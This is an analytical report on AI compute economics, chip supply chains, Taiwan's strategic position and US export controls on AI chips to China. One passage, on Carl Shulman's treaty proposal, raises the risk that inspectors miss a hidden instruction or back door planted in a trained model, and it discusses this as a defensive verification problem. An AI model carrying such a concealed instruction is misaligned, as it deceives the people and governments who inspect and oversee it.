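About 32,000 H100s could complete this training run in 90 days, for roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour each. Anthropic has far more compute than that, so the final training run doesn't explain its dependence on chip suppliers. By Dylan Patel's estimate, final training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's compute, so halving the compute they need would save about 5 percent of the total. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

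#### Why efficiency can increase demand

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. People had found many new uses for the cheaper steam power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited this "Jevons paradox" during the panic over DeepSeek.

Whether the same happens with chips depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose the compute needed for each task falls by a factor *k* and the price falls with it. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers buy *k*^ε times as many tasks, and the total compute changes by a factor of

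*k*^ε ÷ *k* = *k*^(ε − 1)

Greater efficiency increases chip sales only when the elasticity of demand is above one. With a sixfold gain in efficiency and an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy almost 15 times as many tasks, and demand for compute rises about 2.4-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 2.4 times as many tasks, and demand for compute falls by about 60 percent.

Rents for old chips suggest that demand has more than kept up so far. In an early-2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel put the cost of owning and running an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. Customers paid around $2 an hour in 2024, and some AI developers later agreed to pay as much as $2.40 for two or three more years. Rents rose this high even though Nvidia's newer chips do much more work for the money, which one might have expected to lower the H100's rent to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in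 2027.

Dylan Patel argues that better models make old chips more valuable. An H100 can produce more tokens with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4 because the newer model uses fewer of its weights for each token. Customers will also pay much more for the newer model's tokens because they are more useful. If Nvidia could make enough new chips, rents for old ones would still fall.

This evidence doesn't show that the elasticity is above one, because models became more useful at the same time as they became cheaper to run, and better quality raises demand at any price. If models stopped improving but engineers kept making them cheaper, chip sales could fall, much as investors feared in 2025.

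A developer that finds more efficient methods cannot easily use them just to cut its spending, because its rivals soon learn the same methods and use their savings to build better models.

### Outbidding other buyers

A developer that cannot do without scarce chips can try to secure them before anyone else. Dylan Patel predicts on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic will together control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. Each started 2026 with about two gigawatts and was on course to finish it with more than five.

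The forecast can be checked with Patel's own figures. He expects the two companies to take about 30 percent of new capacity in 2026, 40 to 50 percent in 2027 and 70 to 80 percent in 2028. The table uses the midpoints of these ranges and assumes that the world had 50 gigawatts before 2026, which fits his total of just over 200 gigawatts. It also assumes that each year's chips do twice as much work per watt as the previous year's. That rate is consistent with Patel's statement that new chips are three to five times as efficient as the previous generation, which is usually about two years older.

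| Year of installation | World capacity added (GW) | Share of OpenAI and Anthropic | Their capacity (GW) | Relative work per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 50 | 8% | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 9 | 2 |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 22.5 | 4 |
| 2028 | 70 | 75% | 52.5 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 44% | 88 | – |

The two companies would have only 44 percent of the gigawatts but about 61 percent of the computing capacity, because their chips would be newer than average. That 61 percent depends heavily on their taking three quarters of the new capacity installed in 2028. If they took half, their share of computing capacity would be about 45 percent. They would need roughly 58 percent of that year's new capacity to have more than half of the total.

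#### What would have to go right

Renting 88 gigawatts at $15 million a year per megawatt would cost the two developers $1.3 trillion a year, and Dylan Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million or more per megawatt to win so much of the new supply. If they paid $25 million for all of it, the bill would be $2.2 trillion a year. In mid-2026 their combined revenue was about $21 billion a quarter, an annual rate of about $84 billion. The developers do not have to pay for the construction themselves, but cloud companies and lenders would have to believe that the developers could pay the rent.

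Model developers would also have to keep earning more from each megawatt than other companies can. Patel admits that this becomes harder if safety concerns or regulation stop them from releasing their best models. OpenAI did not release one of its Astra models in the autumn of 2026, although a later version came out in November. Local limits on data centres could also raise costs.

Finally, other companies have to be willing to rent out their chips, and Google, Meta and Amazon may prefer to keep theirs for their own products. Patel sees Meta and SpaceX as the only plausible candidates for third contender, because both can pay for data centres before finding a customer and decide later whether to use the capacity or rent it out.

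Dwarkesh Patel suggested that expensive compute might also favour the leaders through what economists call the Alchian–Allen effect. If good apples cost $2 and poor ones $1, a shipping charge of $1 on each makes the good apples only 1.5 times as expensive instead of twice, so more people choose them. The effect does not occur in the example Dylan Patel then gave, in which an hour on a chip produces a million tokens of Anthropic's Opus or two million of its cheaper model, Sonnet. When the chip's hourly rent rises from $2 to $3, a million Opus tokens go from $2 to $3 and a million Sonnet tokens from $1 to $1.50, so Opus still costs twice as much. The effect would help only a developer whose better model needs about as much compute as its rivals' models.

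#### Renting is a limited kind of control

Patel counts compute as Anthropic's even when Amazon owns the chips, sells Claude to its own customers and shares the revenue with Anthropic. Long contracts protect a developer from rising prices. OpenAI signed mostly five-year deals, while Anthropic was more cautious and later had to look for capacity at short notice. If one developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and a latecomer rents the same number at $2.40, the first pays about $350 million less a year. But when the contract ends, the owner can charge more or keep the chips.

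Outbidding rivals protects a developer against losing compute to them, but does not make it less dependent on Nvidia, TSMC or the memory makers. High bids also show these suppliers how much more they could charge, and Dylan Patel expects them to raise their prices in response. However, a developer that bought a third of all new chips would have some bargaining power, because a supplier might struggle to replace such a large customer.

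### AI that improves AI

Developers already use their models to design chips and do AI research. OpenAI says its models helped it take the Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start with the hiring of the team, but they still consider this extremely fast. OpenAI told them that AI had reduced the area of two kinds of circuit on the chip by 8 and 10 percent. The reduction for the whole chip is smaller because it contains many other parts.

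Faster design shortens only the early part of the process. If OpenAI started the design about nine months before the tape-out in November 2025 and gets most of its chips at the end of 2027, the whole project will take nearly three years. Halving the design phase would bring the chips forward by four or five months. The rest of the time goes on manufacturing, testing and waiting for factory capacity, and AI has not yet shortened these steps much.

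AI can also get more out of existing chips. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes programs and tests them, had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. That is a lot of compute for a company of Google's size, but it barely reduces the company's need for new chips.

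AI that can do most of an AI researcher's job could have a much larger effect. Some people expect recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. This would make a developer less dependent on human researchers, but it could make chips even more important. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for planning and programming and five for running experiments. If AI did the planning and programming instantly, the project would still take five days. To go faster, the developer would need more compute for its experiments or an AI that could learn as much from fewer of them. The AI doing the research would also need chips to run on.

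Dylan Patel expects developers to move compute from customers to research, but doing so is expensive. In Dwarkesh Patel's example, a developer moves 2 of its 20 gigawatts. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the developer gives up $200 billion a year in revenue.

Dylan Patel believes this shift has begun, because Anthropic kept adding compute in mid-2026 while its revenue grew more slowly than before. Weaker demand or a delay in releasing new models could also explain the slowdown. If Patel is right, better AI is making developers want more chips.

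Self-improving AI would reduce model developers' dependence on chip suppliers if it found much more efficient ways to learn, or if it helped new companies manufacture chips. More efficient learning could come quickly because it only requires new software. New chip manufacturers would still have to obtain lithography machines, build clean rooms and spend years improving yields, unless AI could shorten those steps too.

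### How chip companies respond

Chip companies have tried to keep their customers by investing in them. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a nonbinding plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia instead contributed $30 billion when OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips.

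Nvidia's investments in model developers make less sense as discounts than as a way to share in the developers' profits and keep them from switching to other chips. If Nvidia invests $10 billion and the developer spends it all on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, the stake still costs Nvidia the full $10 billion in a shortage, because it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash.

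AMD has offered much better terms because it has more to gain. OpenAI and Meta receive AMD shares as they buy its chips. Shan and colleagues calculate that if the two companies buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600, the shares will be worth about 105 percent of what the chips cost. AMD's other shareholders pay for this, since each of them then owns a smaller part of the company. AMD's willingness to do this suggests that developers have gained real bargaining power, although AMD still has to get its wafers from TSMC.

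Nvidia can also decide who gets its chips. Cahn's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* describes how Nvidia sent scarce chips to newcomers such as CoreWeave while the big cloud companies were developing their own chips. This gave Nvidia more customers that would not become competitors, but it did less to spread out the final demand, because OpenAI went on to rent much of CoreWeave's capacity. Nvidia's early orders for TSMC's wafers may be a more effective defence, since TSMC cannot use wafers reserved for Nvidia to make Google's TPUs.

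Nvidia also gives away its Nemotron models by publishing their weights. In December 2025 it announced a third generation in three sizes, the largest with about 500 billion weights. *Beyond NVIDIA's Moat* (Cuofano, 2026) argues that Nvidia supports open models because it does not want value and control to end up with a few model developers. Companies have long used this strategy of lowering the price of products that complement their own.

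Nvidia has other reasons to publish models, such as showing customers what its systems can do. It would also share in the profits if closed models win, because it has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models can help Nvidia's competitors too. OpenAI demonstrated Jalapeño with DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and an open-weight model of its own, because anyone could run the same models on Nvidia's chips and compare the results.

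## Do the countries that make the chips control them?

Taiwan and the Netherlands seem to have less power over AI than their companies' market positions suggest. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every accelerator that a developer might buy instead of Nvidia's, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines that print them. But both countries have cut their sales to China under American pressure, and Taiwan has promised to help move part of its chip industry to the United States.

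A country has a chokepoint if production elsewhere would stop without a supplier on its soil. To get leverage from it, the government also needs the legal power to stop that supplier's exports, and others have to believe it would use that power despite the harm to itself. *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that nobody has tested how much leverage smaller countries can get from chokepoints, even though governments are spending billions on AI strategies.

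### How American rules apply to foreign factories

The United States claims authority over many goods that no American company makes or sells. One of its rules covers products based on the parts they contain, and another based on how the factory made them.

Under the de minimis rule, selling a foreign product to China can require an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. For a $200 million machine, the limit is $50 million of such parts. ASML's EUV machines use a light source developed in San Diego. American officials reportedly checked whether the machines exceeded the limit, found that they did not, and turned to persuading the Dutch government to block a sale to China. In October 2023 the United States lowered the limit to zero for some of ASML's older DUV machines if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs, so a single American part was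 enough to exceed it.

The foreign direct product rule can cover a chip with no American parts at all. For a chip from TSMC, it works like this:

1. An American company uses American technology to build a machine that deposits thin layers of material on wafers.
2. TSMC installs the machine in Taiwan and cannot run the fab without it.
3. Because of that machine, American law treats the fab's chips as the "direct product" of American technology.
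4. If the chip is powerful enough and bound for China, or the customer is on a particular list, TSMC needs a licence from the US Commerce Department.
5. If TSMC ships the chip without a licence, it risks a fine of up to twice the value of the sale. It could also lose access to American machines, spare parts and software.

In May 2020, the United States used a version of this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Huawei had brought in about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue the year before. But all of TSMC's revenue depended on American equipment, so the company stopped taking Huawei's orders. The United States extended the rule to AI chips for China in 2022, and to more chipmaking equipment in 2024.

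The threat behind the rule has limits, because if the United States cut TSMC off from American equipment, it would also stop the production of Nvidia's chips. TSMC obeys because losing some Chinese customers hurts it far less than a fight with the US government would. A demand that threatened most of its business would be much harder to enforce.

### What the Netherlands and South Korea have conceded

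In 2019 the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse. In September 2023 it began to require licences for the better DUV machines, and a few months later it partly withdrew one it had granted. But it did not agree to a complete ban, and China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly of older machines.

The Netherlands gave up sales, but in return it kept the right to decide on each licence. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two models of DUV machine that the United States had been controlling directly. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls of their own, but not Taiwan or South Korea.

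According to Bond University, the American campaign showed that the United States does not itself control the technology it wants to deny China. This was true of EUV in 2019, when Washington had to ask the Dutch to withhold it. But the Dutch rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML needs its American light source. The Dutch also negotiate largely alone, because national governments in the European Union decide on export licences.

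South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix dominate high-bandwidth memory, but they now have to ask Washington for permission to keep their large memory fabs in China running. These fabs need American equipment, which the American export controls of October 2022 would have cut off, so Washington gave the companies a one-year exemption and then an open-ended one. In August 2025 it announced that it would end the exemption, and it later approved shipments for 2026 only.

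South Korea also promised in 2025 to invest $350 billion in the United States, much of it in shipbuilding. In exchange for this and other commitments, it got lower tariffs and a promise that its chips would be treated no worse than those of any exporter with at least as much chip trade. In practice that exporter is Taiwan, so a better deal for Taiwan should help South Korea too.

### The silicon shield

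Taiwan has its security at stake as well as sales, because China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Some Taiwanese, including the former president Tsai Ing-wen, have described the chip industry as a "silicon shield", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The idea is that China will not attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

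China's need for Taiwan's chips protects Taiwan less than it used to. Since the American controls began, Chinese companies have been unable to buy TSMC's best chips and have turned to SMIC. America's need for Taiwan's chips has grown with AI, and Goldstein warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) against letting it become a trap for the United States.

An attacker could also benefit without capturing the fabs. Capturing them would probably be useless, since they could not run for long without foreign machines, parts and chemicals. But missiles could destroy them or cut off their power without any troops landing. The shield therefore works only if destroying the fabs would hurt China more than its rivals.

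There is little evidence that the shield has kept the peace so far. China did not invade in the decades before TSMC was founded in 1987 either, and it has other reasons for caution, such as the difficulty of invading by sea and the risk of war with the United States.

Taiwan cannot easily use its chips as an open threat. Threatening a cut-off would give every customer a reason to look elsewhere and would endanger the American support that the shield is meant to secure. President Lai Ching-te instead presents the country as a trusted partner that keeps its promises to supply the world (Taipei Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026)). Taiwan did try once to use chips as leverage, in September 2025, when it announced restrictions on exports to South Africa after that country downgraded Taiwan's representative office. It suspended the restrictions within days.

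### What a war would cost

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a January 2024 estimate by Bloomberg Economics that a war over Taiwan could cost $10 trillion, about 10 percent of the world's annual output. The estimate assumes that a Chinese invasion would draw in the United States, that the fighting would stay local, and that China would lose much of its trade with the United States and its allies. In this scenario, factories without Taiwanese chips would stop making many laptops and phones, carmakers would suffer, and financial markets would fall.

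On these assumptions, Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40 percent in the first year, China's by 16.7 percent and America's by 6.7 percent. Bloomberg estimated that a blockade without a war would reduce world output by about 5 percent.

Bloomberg's $10 trillion estimate therefore covers the cost of a war, including more than lost chips. Losing a year of Nvidia's data-centre sales, now about $430 billion, would equal about 4 percent of that estimate. The damage would be larger than the lost sales, because people use these chips to produce things worth more than the chips. The estimate also predates most of the AI boom, so it probably understates what losing Taiwanese chips would cost today.

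### Paying for protection with factories

The United States depends on Taiwan's chips, which gives it a reason both to defend Taiwan and to move the factories elsewhere. The Lowy Institute warns that Taiwan's strength in chips can become leverage against the island.

President Donald Trump has accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip industry. Ben Thompson gives a different history in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, an article in his business newsletter, Stratechery. American companies began sending chips to Asia in the 1960s to have wires attached, work that paid about $2.50 an hour in the United States and $0.19 in Taiwan. Thompson adds that the American government deliberately encouraged this.

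The amount TSMC has promised to invest in Arizona has grown more than twentyfold since 2020. The figures up to 2024 come from Global Construction Review and the later ones from NIST (2026), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

| Date | Total promised | What Washington was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | Cutting Huawei off from TSMC |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Preparing chip subsidies under a law passed that August |
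| April 2024 | $65 billion | Offering TSMC $6.6 billion in grants |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Threatening tariffs on chips |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Carrying out a trade deal with Taiwan |

The timing suggests that American pressure and subsidies mattered, but demand was growing as well. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed the latest increase to strong demand from American customers. Announced investment may also exceed what is actually spent. On 4 December 2026 Trump put the total at $365 billion, apparently because he counted the July increase twice. TSMC told Reuters that it was still $265 billion (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The White House repeated the higher figure the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

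#### The January 2026 deal

Under a trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. Taiwan also promised $250 billion in credit guarantees (Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*). NIST describes the second $250 billion as additional investment, but a credit guarantee is a promise to repay lenders only if the borrower cannot. In return, the United States set a general tariff of 15 percent on Taiwanese goods.

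The deal also linked future chip tariffs to construction. While a company is building an American fab, it may import chips equal to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the tariff. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company whose American fabs make 100 chips could then import 150 more tariff-free, for total American sales of 250. To avoid the tariff entirely, it would have to make at least 40 percent (100/250) of the chips it sells in America at its American fabs.

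Taiwan has resisted larger demands. In 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan the other half. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her negotiators would not agree. After the January deal, Lutnick spoke of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and Cheng called that impossible. Taiwan also limits the export of TSMC's newest processes, so the best fabs stay on the island.

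#### A tariff with a large hole

The United States has been reluctant to tax the chips its AI companies need. Its 25 percent chip tariff took effect in January 2026 but exempted chips for American data centres. As a result, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of the year, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). If the tariff had applied to all of them, American importers would initially have had to pay $35.8 billion.

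This makes the threat less credible, but the government has not dropped it. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, and the government had not published it by late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). Lutnick has said a broad chip tariff is coming, but companies committed to American production will not have to pay it (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

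In the January deal, Taiwan made expensive promises in return for terms that Washington can reopen. The deal also left the tariffs on other goods unsettled. In July the United States set a 10 percent tariff on certain Taiwanese products, and Cheng said the final rate would depend on an investigation into alleged overcapacity in Taiwan's factories (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). In November she said the uncertainty was over, but the government was still hoping to keep the 15 percent agreement, according to DIGITIMES's *美國關稅不確定性消除* (2026).

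### Would selling chips to China make Taiwan safer?

Thompson argues that American export controls have made an attack on Taiwan more likely. In the past, China and the United States both needed TSMC, and a war would have deprived both of its chips. Under the controls, China learned to manage with less, while American AI came to depend completely on Taiwan. China also had a reason to wait, because its military and industrial strength was growing relative to America's. But if AI were about to give the United States an overwhelming military advantage, waiting would become dangerous for China, and it could destroy the fabs that advantage depended on.

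Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let TSMC make chips for Huawei again. He would also close the loopholes in the ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, so that Chinese companies would have to keep buying from Taiwan. He admits parts of this plan are distasteful and even dangerous.

The argument is easier to assess if it is written as a condition. China gains from destroying the fabs only if

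*B* > *C* + *W*

Here *B* is the benefit to China of depriving the United States of chips, *C* is the cost of losing its own supply from Taiwan, and *W* is every other cost of the attack. Thompson wants to raise *C* by making China depend on TSMC, and to lower *B* by letting China keep up in AI.

Raising *C* would probably make little difference by itself. If China bought $50 billion of Taiwanese-made AI chips a year, they would cost about a quarter of one percent of its annual output. The chips would be worth more than that to China, but Bloomberg estimates that China would lose a total of 16.7 percent of output in a war. So the argument depends mainly on *B*, and on whether Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI is about to leave them defenceless.

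Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects to the other half of the plan, selling chips to China. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes him comparing such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If advanced AI is that dangerous, Thompson's policy would reduce the risk of an attack on Taiwan by giving a rival the capability that the United States fears. Which risk is greater depends on how decisive AI turns out to be in war. If it is more decisive, China has more reason to attack when cut off from chips, but the United States also gives away a larger advantage by selling them.

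China could also buy accelerators for several years and then destroy Taiwan's fabs. It would keep its stock, and nobody could easily replace their chips. Dependence on Taiwan would restrain China only while it needed more chips than it already had. The Chinese government wants its own chip industry regardless of what the United States sells, and Thompson's stricter ban on equipment would give it another reason to build one.

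An attack might not end America's lead right away, either. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and the attack stops all new supply except China's own. If China adds 10 units a year, it needs nine years to catch up. If its stock doubles every year, it passes the United States in the fourth year. Fabs in Arizona and South Korea would give the United States more time. An attack therefore makes more sense if China can already make many chips. This supports Thompson's ban on equipment more than his wish to sell chips.

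### Building fabs at home

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw a different conclusion from the same danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade at 10 percent or more. They argue that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the entire CHIPS Act, the American subsidy law of 2022, and that it could even give China a decisive advantage.

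One proposal is for governments to subsidise advanced fabs at home. Its supporters compare this to the Manhattan Project, which spent heavily on enriching uranium at Oak Ridge as well as on designing the bomb at Los Alamos. Domestic fabs would be much riskier to attack than foreign ones, since a missile strike on Arizona, for example, would be an attack on the United States itself. They would also improve a country's bargaining position with its suppliers.

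Even with American fabs, the United States would depend on Taiwan for years. In January 2026, Thompson noted that chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TSMC's research is in Taiwan too. In early 2025 the White House reportedly suggested that TSMC take over Intel's fabs, but Thompson thought this would not work because the two companies use different machines, chemicals and transistor layouts at nearly every step. TSMC would have to rebuild the fabs to its own design.

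Thompson also worries about older chips, which go into cars and refrigerators as well as AI servers. TSMC makes many of them in fabs that it paid off long ago, so no private company has a reason to build new fabs for them in America. Subsidies for only the most advanced chips would leave America dependent on TSMC for older ones.

He doubts that chip designers will pay much extra to insure themselves against a war that may never happen. They are more likely to support Samsung or Intel because TSMC is not building enough capacity. TSMC's investment hardly grew between 2021 and 2024, while demand for AI chips rose sharply. Its customers bear much of the cost of this caution in lost sales.

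If the United States builds enough fabs at home, it will have less reason to defend Taiwan. A US scholar cited in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should diversify as chip sector expands overseas* (2026) advises the island not to become too dependent on chips and to keep resources for other industries while it expands production abroad. TSMC's Arizona fabs also benefit Taiwan by tying its most important company to American customers and politicians, but these ties give the United States a reason to protect TSMC, not necessarily Taiwan.

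### Asking for assurances while it is still possible

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks suppliers should use their position before it weakens. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he says that if AI could do nearly all human work, the country with the best AI might gain enormous economic and military power within a few years. It might then no longer need anything from the allies that had helped make this possible.

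Shulman's example is the Netherlands. The leading models belong to American companies, which are subject to American law, but making the chips that run them requires Dutch machines, and American export controls require Dutch cooperation. He advises the Dutch to seek assurances now, perhaps in a treaty, that they will share in the benefits. The United States could promise, for example, not to claim the resources of the oceans and space for itself, and not to use AI to interfere in its allies' elections.

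Because a promise of this kind is worth little if nobody can check it, Shulman wants the Netherlands to develop enough AI expertise to examine American models, and to station its own people at the data centres that train them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the United States could switch to a different model later. Shulman conceded that inspectors might fail to find a hidden instruction in a finished model, just as governments could not be sure of finding every back door in Microsoft Windows. Allies could instead build the code and training data together, or share the recipe so that each country could train its own copy.

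Not everyone expects such a sudden change, but the advice does not depend entirely on it, because Dutch leverage will also shrink if China learns to build EUV machines. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, one speaker advised European leaders to give up the "pipe dream of total independence" and build on strengths such as ASML and the British chip designer Arm. Strengthening ASML would preserve Dutch leverage for longer, while Shulman's plan would use that leverage to secure commitments that could outlast it.

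The Netherlands would find it hard to decide what to threaten. Chipmakers already own hundreds of EUV machines, so a ban on new ones would slow the growth of AI without stopping it. Refusing to service the existing machines would work faster, but it would badly damage ASML and invite American retaliation. The Netherlands could more plausibly ask for assurances each time the US government wants a new restriction on China. Its exemption in December 2024 shows that it can get concessions, although that one concerned who issues export licences, not who benefits from AI.

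## What have chip export controls achieved?

The Netherlands and Taiwan gave up some sales to China because the United States wanted to limit the compute available to Chinese AI developers. American controls on AI chips have been in force for four years, so they are the best test yet of how much power chips give a government. China has far less compute than the United States, and its developers expect the newest rules to delay their models. But smuggling, overseas rentals and repeated changes of policy have weakened the controls, and China has used its minerals to retaliate.

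### Why governments chose chips

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to control than other parts of AI. Large AI projects are easy to detect, because thousands of chips in one place need a big building and a lot of power. Chips are easier to withhold than data or models. Officials can measure a chip's performance and write a limit into law. And a government has to regulate only a handful of chipmakers.

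Sastry and colleagues also warned that controls would encourage smuggling and give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry, and that better algorithms would let developers do more with the chips they had. All of this has since happened in China.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules limited both how fast a chip sold to China could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on its A100 and H100 chips and selling them as the A800 and H800. A year later the United States banned those as well, with a stricter limit on calculation. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates about 15 percent as fast as its H200 but reads from memory very quickly. This arguably makes it better than the H100 at running models, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

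ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimates how many of these chips China bought. To compare different chip models, it converts the numbers into H100-equivalents, based on how many operations each chip can do per second.

| Period | Nvidia chips China could buy | Estimated sales | H100-equivalents | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 31,000 |
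| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 149,000 |

The 2022 rules did not stop the trade, since yearly sales of computing power to China rose fivefold after they took effect. The 2023 rules had more effect. Sales to China stayed level while the rest of the world bought far more chips than before.

The Trump administration then changed direction several times. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, which froze Chinese orders. In July it said it would grant the licences. Blablová and Rahman recount that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personally lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion.

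On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. Officials had previously refused such sales by default. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told them to judge each application on its merits instead. The bureau also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. This let the government collect money, because chips made in Taiwan would incur a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country for testing, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk left the H200 orders out of its count because they seemed to be "in regulatory limbo".

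In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence just as its parent does, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

#### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in another company's data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception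 for American companies there.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate a chip's score, one multiplies its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Under the rule, a Chinese start-up can still rent a few hundred H100s, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites, because the limit applies to the sites combined.

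Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Asian data-centre companies have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A fall would be expected if Chinese customers were leaving, but a month of prices is weak evidence.

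### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
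| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

This is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. Other estimates are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 at 15 percent and the United States' share at 75 percent.

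The smuggling estimate is especially uncertain. While ChinaTalk was preparing it, news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That case alone led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones in a large cluster, because Nvidia will not repair them.

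Much of the compute in Chinese-designed chips also came from abroad. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, each with one processor die, and 650,000 of its 910Cs, each with two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. TSMC unknowingly made an estimated two to three million such dies for Huawei, enough for all of these chips, although SMIC supplied some of the dies used. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of a 910C also found high-bandwidth memory from South Korea.

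#### The view from orbit

Because large data centres are so easy to detect, outsiders can check some of these numbers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, because a data centre has to remove nearly all the electricity it uses as heat. The cooling was enough for 286 megawatts of computers in four buildings, three of which were already running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. With ChinaTalk's conversion for the older chip, the calculation is roughly

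105,000 Ascend 910Cs × 0.76 + 8,000 Ascend 910Bs × 0.34 ≈ 82,500 H100-equivalents

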